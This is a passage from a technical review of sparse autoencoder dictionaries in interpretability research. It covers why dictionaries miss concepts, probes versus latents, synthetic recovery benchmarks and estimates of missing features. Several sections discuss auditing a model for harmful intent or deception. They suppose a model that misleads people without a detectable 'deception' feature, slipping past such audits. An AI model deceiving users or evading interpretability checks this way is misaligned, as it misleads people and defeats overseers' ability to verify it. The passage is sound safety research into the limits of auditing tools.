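A dictionary may also lack a latent because the concept was rare or missing in its training data, as the frequency rule for chemical elements and cities would predict. The DeepMind dictionaries may be an example. They were trained on a chat model's activations, but the model was reading ordinary web text presented as user prompts, with none of its own replies.

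Smith and colleagues retrained some of the dictionaries on real chats and gave others a shorter period of extra training on chats. Both approaches helped about equally, and the extra training closed about half of the gap between the latents and the linear probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the mix made no significant difference. Lack of relevant text was therefore part of the problem but probably not all of it.

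Kissane and colleagues had found a similar pattern for the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's activations that affects whether the model declines a request. Dictionaries trained on web text captured it poorly, and those trained on chats did better. Muhamed and colleagues trained dictionaries on text from a single field, so that the field's rare concepts appeared often enough to be learned.

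*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* isolates the effect of training data more cleanly by training dictionaries for one image model with and without the photographs of tench. A single latent in the capped design identified tench with an F1 score of 0.98 when the photographs were included, while the best combination of latents scored 0.80 when they were left out.

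In the design with a sparsity penalty, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, although the image model was unchanged. The best combination then had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 61%. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate, with an error of about one in 100,000. So a dictionary can lack a dedicated latent for a concept that a linear classifier can separate almost perfectly.

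The same result is somewhat encouraging, because latents learned from the other nine classes still picked out most of the tench. But the researchers needed labelled photographs of tench to find the right combination of latents.

### Human concepts and the model's own

The model's concepts may also differ from those of the person searching it, a possibility Sharkey and colleagues raise in a 2025 survey of open problems in interpretability. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it.

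The first-letter task makes such a mismatch measurable. For each letter in each of the 36 dictionaries, *A Geometric View* takes the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents match their letter closely. In the most common case, the latent fires on 97% of the letter's tokens, but its total firings are 2.7 times the number of those tokens, so only about 36% of its firings (0.97 ÷ 2.7) are on tokens that start with the letter.

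A latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and across the alphabet the extra tokens tend to have the letter as their second letter. The latents seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start". But a probe can predict the first letter from the activations with 96% accuracy, so we cannot conclude that the model has only the vaguer concept.

A reader of the DeepMind study suggested that a dictionary might find "schmarmful intent", the model's own concept, which almost always matches the human concept of harmful intent. A latent for it would score worse on human labels than a probe but might predict the model's behaviour better. The reader proposed testing latents on how well they predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

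This would be a fairer test of whether the dictionary describes the model correctly. But it would make failed searches even harder for an auditor to interpret. A model could have its own concept close to "misleading the user" and act on it, while every latent in the dictionary failed a test based on the human definition.

### What a probe's success proves

In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Marks argued that these experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether a dictionary is complete. Even if a dictionary split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, a classifier based on a few of those latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

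One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. The researcher counted this against dictionaries whether the cause is how they were trained or that harmful intent is not a real concept for the model.

Marks is right that a dictionary is not proven incomplete when a probe outperforms it, especially if the probe was trained with labels and the dictionary without them. But the argument does not support absence claims. If a complete dictionary can lack a latent for harmful intent, then an auditor cannot infer from a missing latent that the model has no information about harmful intent, even if the dictionary is complete.

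Another objection is that the probe may be using a correlate, something that tends to accompany the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear case in a task that required distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The linear probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so its success on this task is very weak evidence that the model represents AI authorship.

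The new jailbreaks and decoys make it less likely that the probe detects a simple correlate of harmful intent instead of the intent itself, but the study did not test whether the model uses the direction the probe found. The "short" experiment included such a test, but only for spelling.

Probes can also learn mistakes in their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the majority vote considerably more often than a linear probe did. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the latent's weights did not depend on them.

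Needing labels is a more serious limitation when nobody can produce the right ones. Marks gives the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it thinks is correct from one that reports what the human thinks is correct. Examples where the model and the human agree cannot teach a probe this difference, because the answer is the same either way. Marks sees more promise for interpretability in problems like this, where data cannot isolate the thought process being studied. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise often if researchers put real effort into creating the data.

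If they do arise, a dictionary may be one of the few tools available. But an auditor would have no probe to compare it with, so they could not easily tell whether the latent for the relevant concept was missing or unreliable.

### Discovery and empty searches

*Position* accepts most of these negative results because it argues for using dictionaries mainly to discover unknown concepts. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of news headlines predict how many people click on them. The researcher trains a dictionary on the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them.

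An unreliable latent does less harm here. Suppose one of the selected latents seems to represent surprise but fires on only half of the surprising headlines. Once the researcher has the idea of surprise, they can label all the headlines for it without the latent and check whether surprise predicts clicks. *Position* concedes that unreliability does direct harm in detection, because there the latent's reading is the final answer.

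Dictionaries have led to useful discoveries of this kind, including the question marks in the DeepMind data. They are not always necessary, since Kantamneni and colleagues traced a similar flaw by reading the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. But a dictionary can suggest many separate patterns at once, while a probe gives only one direction for each set of labels.

The concession about detection also applies to absence claims about known concepts, because checking that a model is not using deception is a detection task. Absence claims about unknown concepts are no easier to support. The researcher can check for surprise because the dictionary suggested it, but a dictionary with no latent for a danger that nobody has thought of gives the researcher nothing to check.

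## Experiments where every true feature is known

Researchers can measure coverage exactly only against a complete list of features, which nobody has for a language model. They can have such a list for synthetic activations, which they build from known features. They choose a set of directions, decide at random which ones are present in each sample, add those together, and train a dictionary on the sums alone. They then compare what the dictionary learned with the original directions.

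### Chess and Othello

An earlier approach used board games, where the rules supply part of the list of true features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 dictionaries on a chess model and over 500 on an Othello model. Both models were trained only to continue written lists of moves, but linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from their activations. Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

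Karvonen and colleagues defined two scores. For coverage, they found the latent with the best F1 score for each property *g* in the list *G*, then averaged:

coverage = (1 ÷ |*G*|) × Σ_g (best F1 of any latent for *g*)

For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that predicted some board property correctly at least 95% of the time when they fired. In another 1,000 games, they predicted each property whenever any of its latents fired, and scored the resulting boards.

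The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and five latents each fire on a different 20 of those positions and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect specificity but only 20% sensitivity, so the best F1 score is 0.33. Board reconstruction is still perfect for this property, because one of the five fires whenever the knight is on f3. But an auditor would need labelled games to learn which five latents to combine.

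The list was also incomplete. The researchers chose strategic concepts such as pins from their own knowledge of chess, and acknowledged that both scores depend on such preconceptions. Several of them later helped build *SAEBench*, which tests dictionaries of language models on labelled concepts such as sentiment. Other researchers used synthetic data, where the list is complete.

### Matching latents to true features

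With synthetic data, researchers usually compare directions. The cosine similarity between a latent's direction d and a true feature's direction f is

cos(d, f) = (d · f) ÷ (‖d‖ ‖f‖)

The cosine similarity between a true feature's direction and a latent's direction is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Under one common rule, a feature counts as recovered if its similarity to some latent passes a threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.95.

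Whether a feature counts as recovered can depend on the threshold. In the three-latent dictionary from the first section, the "insecure code" latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.8 to the true "flaw" direction, (0, 1). The flaw feature therefore counts as recovered at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Under this rule, one latent can also count for several features. If two true features are 60 degrees apart, a latent halfway between them has a similarity of 0.87 to both, even though it doesn't distinguish them. One-to-one matching prevents this double counting. An algorithm pairs latents with features, using each at most once, to maximize total similarity. Researchers often report the average similarity of the pairs, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

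An MCC averages similarity over matched pairs, so it does not measure coverage. A value of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the pairs match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every pair has a similarity of 0.75 and none would pass a threshold of 0.8. The matching algorithm also assigns partners to latents that match nothing well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions can produce the same pairs even when few of those pairs are closely aligned.

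In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), dictionaries partly matched the true features but recovered very few of them. The experiments covered 200 dictionaries, each trained on data with 256 true features. Depending on the settings, a typical feature's best match had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, the dictionaries recovered a total of 215 features out of a possible 51,200, or 0.42%.

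### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They used 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each sample. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and had it use about 20 at a time, so its size and sparsity matched those of the true features. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

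The experiments tested four dictionary designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the total over a batch of activations. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka dictionaries are nested, so the first few latents must rebuild activations without the rest.

When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features at a threshold of 0.8, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

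A dictionary can rebuild activations without the right directions because, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 add up to nearly the same activation. The training loss doesn't favour the true set over another that fits equally well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits how many directions each activation can use, which allows fewer of these alternatives.

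### Random baselines on real models

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked instead how well a dictionary could score if they prevented part of it from learning. Their baselines differ from the untrained models of Heap and colleagues because here the model is fully trained and the dictionary is partly random. They used three:

- **Random decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only when each latent fires.
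- **Random encoder:** the projections that determine when latents fire stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- **Nearly random decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

They trained these and ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma. Probing accuracy is measured on single latents chosen with labels, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while its output for the language spoken there stays French.

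| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the nearly random decoder. With the random encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

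Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries. Their summary compares the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline did best on every score. In their significance tests, trained dictionaries were better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

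The nearly random decoder can also partly match true features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. A latent can therefore keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder remains free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which interpretation scores depend on. Such a latent may therefore detect a real concept quite well.

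The random encoder is a better test of how much luck contributes to a score, because training does not determine what its latents respond to. Among 73,728 random projections, some will happen to track a concept such as sentiment, and the probing test selects those. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore much less impressive than it looks when compared with 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the baselines alongside every new dictionary, and they present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment of dictionaries.

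### SynthSAEBench

The features in that synthetic test were independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard synthetic dataset with both properties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Features that share a parent cannot be active together, and weaker correlations connect features across the whole set.

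They recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real dictionary to have fewer latents than its model has features. Of the five designs they tested, Matryoshka did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The gap between dictionaries and probes therefore appears even when every feature is linear, so non-linear concepts can't be its only cause.

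One design, matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones did not. It had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. The dictionary was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

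High scores on this benchmark do not require high coverage. The benchmark's F1 score is an average over latents, and its MCC divides by the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller. With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial dictionary made of the first 4,096 true features, which scores 1.0 on both measures even though the other 12,288 features have no latent.

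In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues tested the harder case of 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They report the highest recovery scores on the benchmark so far. The table gives MCC and F1 scores, with a separate F1 score for the rarest quarter of features. The retuned versions use training methods that revive dead latents, and other adjustments.

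| Dictionary | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Vafaii and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Fewer than 1 |

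How well a dictionary recovers the true features depends partly on tuning. Retuning alone raised JumpReLU's F1 score from 0.33 to 0.85. The ranking of designs also depends on the setting. Matching pursuit did poorly with 4,096 latents but beat the other standard designs with 16,384.

The new method has no encoder. It revises its estimate of which latents are active over several steps, so that raising the estimate for one latent can lower it for another that would explain the same evidence. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is halfway between wet and dry, each cause has a probability of 29%. If the roof is fully wet and the lawn unchanged, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%. They prove that an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum, as most do,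 can't in general reproduce these probabilities exactly.

The results for rare features are encouraging, but these features are far more common than some concepts that real dictionaries miss. The benchmark's rarest features appear in about one sample in 2,000, so a dictionary trained on 200 million samples sees each of them about 100,000 times. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary had a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept mentioned about once in 12 million tokens, which is 6,000 times rarer. Vafaii and colleagues also knew the number of true features and gave their dictionary exactly that many latents. They also turned off one of the benchmark's complications, a rule that ties a specific feature's strength to its parent's. With the recommended 4,096 latents instead, their MCC was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the best of the other methods.

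### Sparse coding and guarantees of recovery

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, also remove the encoder. For each activation x, their method searches for the latent strengths *a*, none of them negative, that minimise

½‖x − W*a* − b‖² + λ Σ *a*ⱼ

where W holds the current directions and b is a constant vector. Next it recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. Then it holds the strengths fixed and improves the directions, with an extra penalty when two latents that are active together point almost the same way. Training repeats these steps many times.

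They tested 16 synthetic settings in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and frequencies ranging from equal to very unequal. Their method recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16. Ordinary dictionaries did well only in the easier settings. The table shows two of them when all features are equally common. Recovery is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

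| True features | Recovery, ReLU | Recovery, TopK | Variance explained, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 40% |

In the last row, TopK explains 40% of the variance with directions barely better than random ones, which would score about 0.14. Korznikov and colleagues recovered 99.9% of features with the same design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against reading such percentages as estimates of one common recovery rate, because they depend on how researchers generated the data and matched the features.

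A dictionary can recover a feature's direction even if the corresponding latent fires incorrectly. With 3,072 features, the ReLU dictionary had a direction score of 0.98, but the correlation between its latents' strengths and the true ones was only 0.83. When Choi and colleagues kept the directions and searched for better strengths, the correlation rose to 0.98, which shows that the encoder had been computing inaccurate strengths for nearly correct directions. In an audit, this kind of error could leave a latent inactive when its concept is present.

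Mathematicians have worked out when recovery is certain. If the true directions are already known, a classical result by Donoho and Elad guarantees that the right strengths can be found whenever the number of active features *k* satisfies

*k* < ½ (1 + 1 ÷ μ)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour, so μ is at least that large. The guarantee then covers at most three active features, and the benchmark has about 34. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Vafaii and colleagues' results show that a method can do well far outside it.

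When the directions are unknown too, recovery requires more conditions. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that alternately estimating strengths and directions, as their method does, recovers both if there are enough samples and the starting directions are already close to the true ones. They do not prove this for their own method, and an auditor of a language model could not check whether the starting directions were close enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and synthetic tests that ordinary dictionaries generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse.

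Other guarantees depend on how features occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) divides latents into groups, gives each group a target firing frequency, and adjusts the latents during training to meet it. A feature is then mostly picked up by a group whose target is close to the feature's frequency. This could help with rare concepts, but the researcher has to choose a range of targets that includes their frequencies.

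In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require, among other conditions, that no two concepts always occur together. If every deceptive passage in the data also mentioned money, nothing in the activations would separate deception from money. Their conditions ensure only that separate training runs nearly agree. They note that it is impossible to evaluate whether the runs agree on the true concepts without knowing those concepts.

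### Whether synthetic results apply to language models

Synthetic data may be easier than real activations because the features are linear directions by construction and researchers can set the dictionary's size and sparsity to the true values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, probes outperform dictionaries, and letting more latents fire raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

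Some synthetic tests may be harder than the real task. Korznikov and colleagues drew their directions at random and packed 20 active features into 100 dimensions. We could check for a feature by measuring how far the activation points in its direction. A feature that is present adds about 1 to this measurement, but even when a feature is absent, the active features typically produce a false reading of about 0.45, positive or negative. With a cut-off of 0.5, roughly 400 absent features would appear to be present, alongside the 20 real ones. A trained model may arrange its features to interfere less, as the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues did.

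Improvements in synthetic recovery seem to carry over only partly to real models. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single latents from Vafaii and colleagues' largest dictionary averaged 78.9% in probing accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the next best design they trained themselves. Their advantage in editing was larger, at 0.83 against 0.75. Choi and colleagues recovered synthetic features almost perfectly but found no clear gain in probing on two small language models. TopK's advantage in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test also seemed to disappear on Gemma, where partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

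We therefore can't take 7–9%, or any other synthetic figure, as an estimate of coverage in a language model. But the synthetic results do show that good reconstruction doesn't imply good coverage, and the data need not be realistic to show this. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, dictionaries that explained the same 71% of the variance recovered between 7% and 43% of the features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. Inferring their coverage from that figure requires a further assumption about how features are arranged in Sonnet, and reconstruction error can't justify that assumption.

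## Estimates of what a dictionary leaves out

Researchers have to use indirect signs to judge what a real model's dictionary is missing. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were orders of magnitude short of a full set, but they had no estimate of the total. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents. If it was one order of magnitude short, the full set has about 120 million features, and if it was two orders short, about 1.2 billion. The missing London boroughs show that the dictionary has gaps, but we can't work out from them which figure is closer.

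A better estimate might come from the part of each activation that a dictionary does not reconstruct, or from comparing several dictionaries of the same model.

### The unexplained part of the activation

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests how much of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, a linear map can predict from the activation x.

If a dictionary lacks a latent for a feature, the error should contain that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A linear probe can often read the strength from the activation, so a linear map should be able to predict this part of the error. In the three-latent dictionary from the first section, for example, no latent points downwards. The dictionary rebuilds a code token at (5, −t) as (5 + 0.75t, 0), which leaves an error of t × (−0.75, −1). Since the activation's second coordinate is −t, a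 linear map can calculate the error on these tokens exactly.

Engels and colleagues used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. This could be partly because the reconstructions were about 10% too short, which leaves an error pointing in the same direction as the activation. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the activations, so the maps were also capturing something else.

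Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, its share of the total variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider, when about the same number of latents fired per token. Widening a dictionary therefore mainly reduced the linear part of the error. They infer that features the dictionary has yet to learn lie mostly in the linear part, and that wider dictionaries may never remove the nonlinear error.

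To check this, they trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The linear-error dictionary's latents also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences fit the theory, but they are small. A more powerful search for the right latent strengths reduced the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder probably isn't its main cause.

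At least some of the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

An auditor can't convert any of these percentages into a number of missing concepts, because rare concepts contribute almost nothing to an average. Suppose a concept appears once in 100 million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance on that token. Leaving it out raises the average unexplained variance by one part in a billion. A dictionary could leave out a million such concepts and lose only 0.1% of the variance. A large error doesn't imply many missing concepts either, because a few features present on most tokens could account for much of it.

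### Latents that only a larger dictionary has

A larger dictionary of the same layer can reveal specific gaps in a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one, then added the latent to the smaller dictionary and measured whether reconstruction improved.

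Adding latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve that dictionary, which suggests they carried new information. Adding more similar latents tended to make it worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. By this cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest.

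One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary might still have represented the phrase through a combination of latents, so Leask and colleagues compared the two dictionaries' errors.

| Dictionary | Error when the "make sure" latent is silent | Error when it fires | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
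| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |

Both dictionaries do worse on these inputs, but the smaller one's error rises twice as much. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary had lost information, although it was never likely to be complete, because it has only 768 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations.

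The comparison can show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but not that the larger one is complete. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling, by 18% at the first and 6% at the last, so there is no sign that it had reached its minimum.

The number of new latents in a larger dictionary is not the number of new concepts, because some new latents combine old concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent them, and a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents could have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. If the colour and the shape each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the larger dictionary, which has 50% more latents and no new concepts.

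Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether the splits made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

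The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts do not. Even so, a count that includes "Einstein", "scientist" and "Germany" as three separate concepts probably counts some information twice.

### Latents that appear in only one training run

Researchers can also compare dictionaries of equal size that differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

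Only 42% of the latents passed, compared with 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. In one run, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model using its description was right 87% of the time. Its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable latents.

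A dictionary that lacks a particular latent may still capture the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of the activation space. The second Pythia dictionary may represent Supreme Court citations through a combination of other latents. The error comparison that Leask and colleagues made for "make sure" could show whether it does, but Paulo and Belrose don't report one for their unshared latents.

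The 30% and 42% agreement figures depend on how the dictionaries were trained as well as on the models. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents per token. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than those with a fixed cap. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement using smaller dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

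### Counting unseen species

Biologists can estimate how many animals they have not caught. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. Statisticians have applied related methods to species that nobody has collected and to words that Shakespeare never used (Cui 2026, *The Statistical Compass*).

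The same calculation can be tried on dictionaries. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from a real model. Suppose two training runs each produce 100 latents, and 30 of them match. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two dictionaries and *m* is the number of matches, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is

N ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 100 × 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 333

The second run found 30% of the latents that the first run found, so we assume it also found 30% of all the concepts. The two runs together found 170 different latents, which would leave about 163 concepts that neither run found.

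Each assumption behind this estimate fails for dictionaries, and the failures push it in different directions.

| Assumption | What happens with dictionaries | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every concept is equally easy to catch | Both runs catch the common concepts | Too low |
| The two catches are independent | The runs use the same text and the same design | Too low |
| Each latent is one real concept | Some latents are spurious, and runs may split or combine concepts differently | Too high |
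| Researchers recognise every match | A fixed similarity cut-off rejects some true matches | Too high |

The first failure alone can make the estimate about half the true total. Suppose there are 20 common concepts that every run learns and 640 rare ones, of which each run learns 80 at random. Two runs will share the 20 common concepts and, on average, 80 × 80 ÷ 640 = 10 of the rare ones. That again makes 30 matches, so the estimate is still 333, but the true total is 660. Adding a million concepts too rare for either run to learn would not change the estimate.

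Spurious latents can inflate the estimate. If 40 of each run's 100 latents are noise that never recurs, only 60 are real, and the estimate should be 60 × 60 ÷ 30 = 120, roughly a third of the original figure.

Paulo and Belrose did not estimate the total number of concepts, and their results give a reason not to. If there were a fixed total of *N* concepts and each run found *n* of them at random, two runs would share a fraction *n*/*N* of their latents, so doubling the dictionary's size would double the fraction. In their experiments, the fraction fell as dictionaries grew. The formula would therefore give a larger *N* for larger dictionaries, even though *N* is supposed to be fixed.

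The nine runs do support a more modest prediction, which requires no assumption about a total. If a tenth run resembles the first nine, slightly under 35% of its latents, or around 11,000, will match nothing in the earlier runs. We can't tell from this how many of the 11,000 would be new concepts rather than new ways of dividing up old ones.

### The strong feature hypothesis

All these estimates make sense only if the model has a definite number of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. Their results are evidence against all three properties in the dictionaries they tested: dictionaries of different sizes gave different units, smaller ones left things out, and larger ones contained units that were combinations. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary's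 size to suit the task.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the harmful-intent study, made a more general argument that distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues summarise Smith's position as saying that the evidence supports only the weak version, in which some features are linear directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that every feature is a direction and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand. A complete catalogue of latents would describe the whole model only if the strong hypothesis were true.

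Smith argues, in part, that nothing in the world determines whether "dog" and "greyhound" should be separate dictionary entries, because "dog" could equally be one simple concept or a combination of many breeds. A dictionary could keep dividing concepts until it had one latent for every example in its training data, and it would then reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining any of it.

Smith also points out that programs have working parts that match nothing in their input or output. A loop counter is an example. A model might have a latent for such a counter, and an auditor who looked only at the texts on which the latent fired would probably call it uninterpretable.

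The most serious objection for safety is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate item. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls such knowledge tacit. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose one move over another without storing the reason in any internal variable. A bacterium behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing, though nothing inside it represents that goal. Similarly, a model might systematically mislead people without having a "deception" feature, and a complete list of its features would then not protect against the deception.

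Templeton and colleagues reasoned that since Claude 3 Sonnet could name boroughs that had no latent in the dictionary, the model must have features that the dictionary lacked. Smith replies that this follows only if models can store knowledge only as linear directions. If some knowledge is tacit, the model may know about a borough without having a feature for it, so counting facts without latents would overestimate the number of missing features.

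These examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but they don't show that language models rely on it for anything dangerous. Smith concedes that most language models don't contain an explicit tree search, and accepts that looking for features is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour. Smith objects to claims that depend on having found everything.

### How the design of a dictionary limits what it finds

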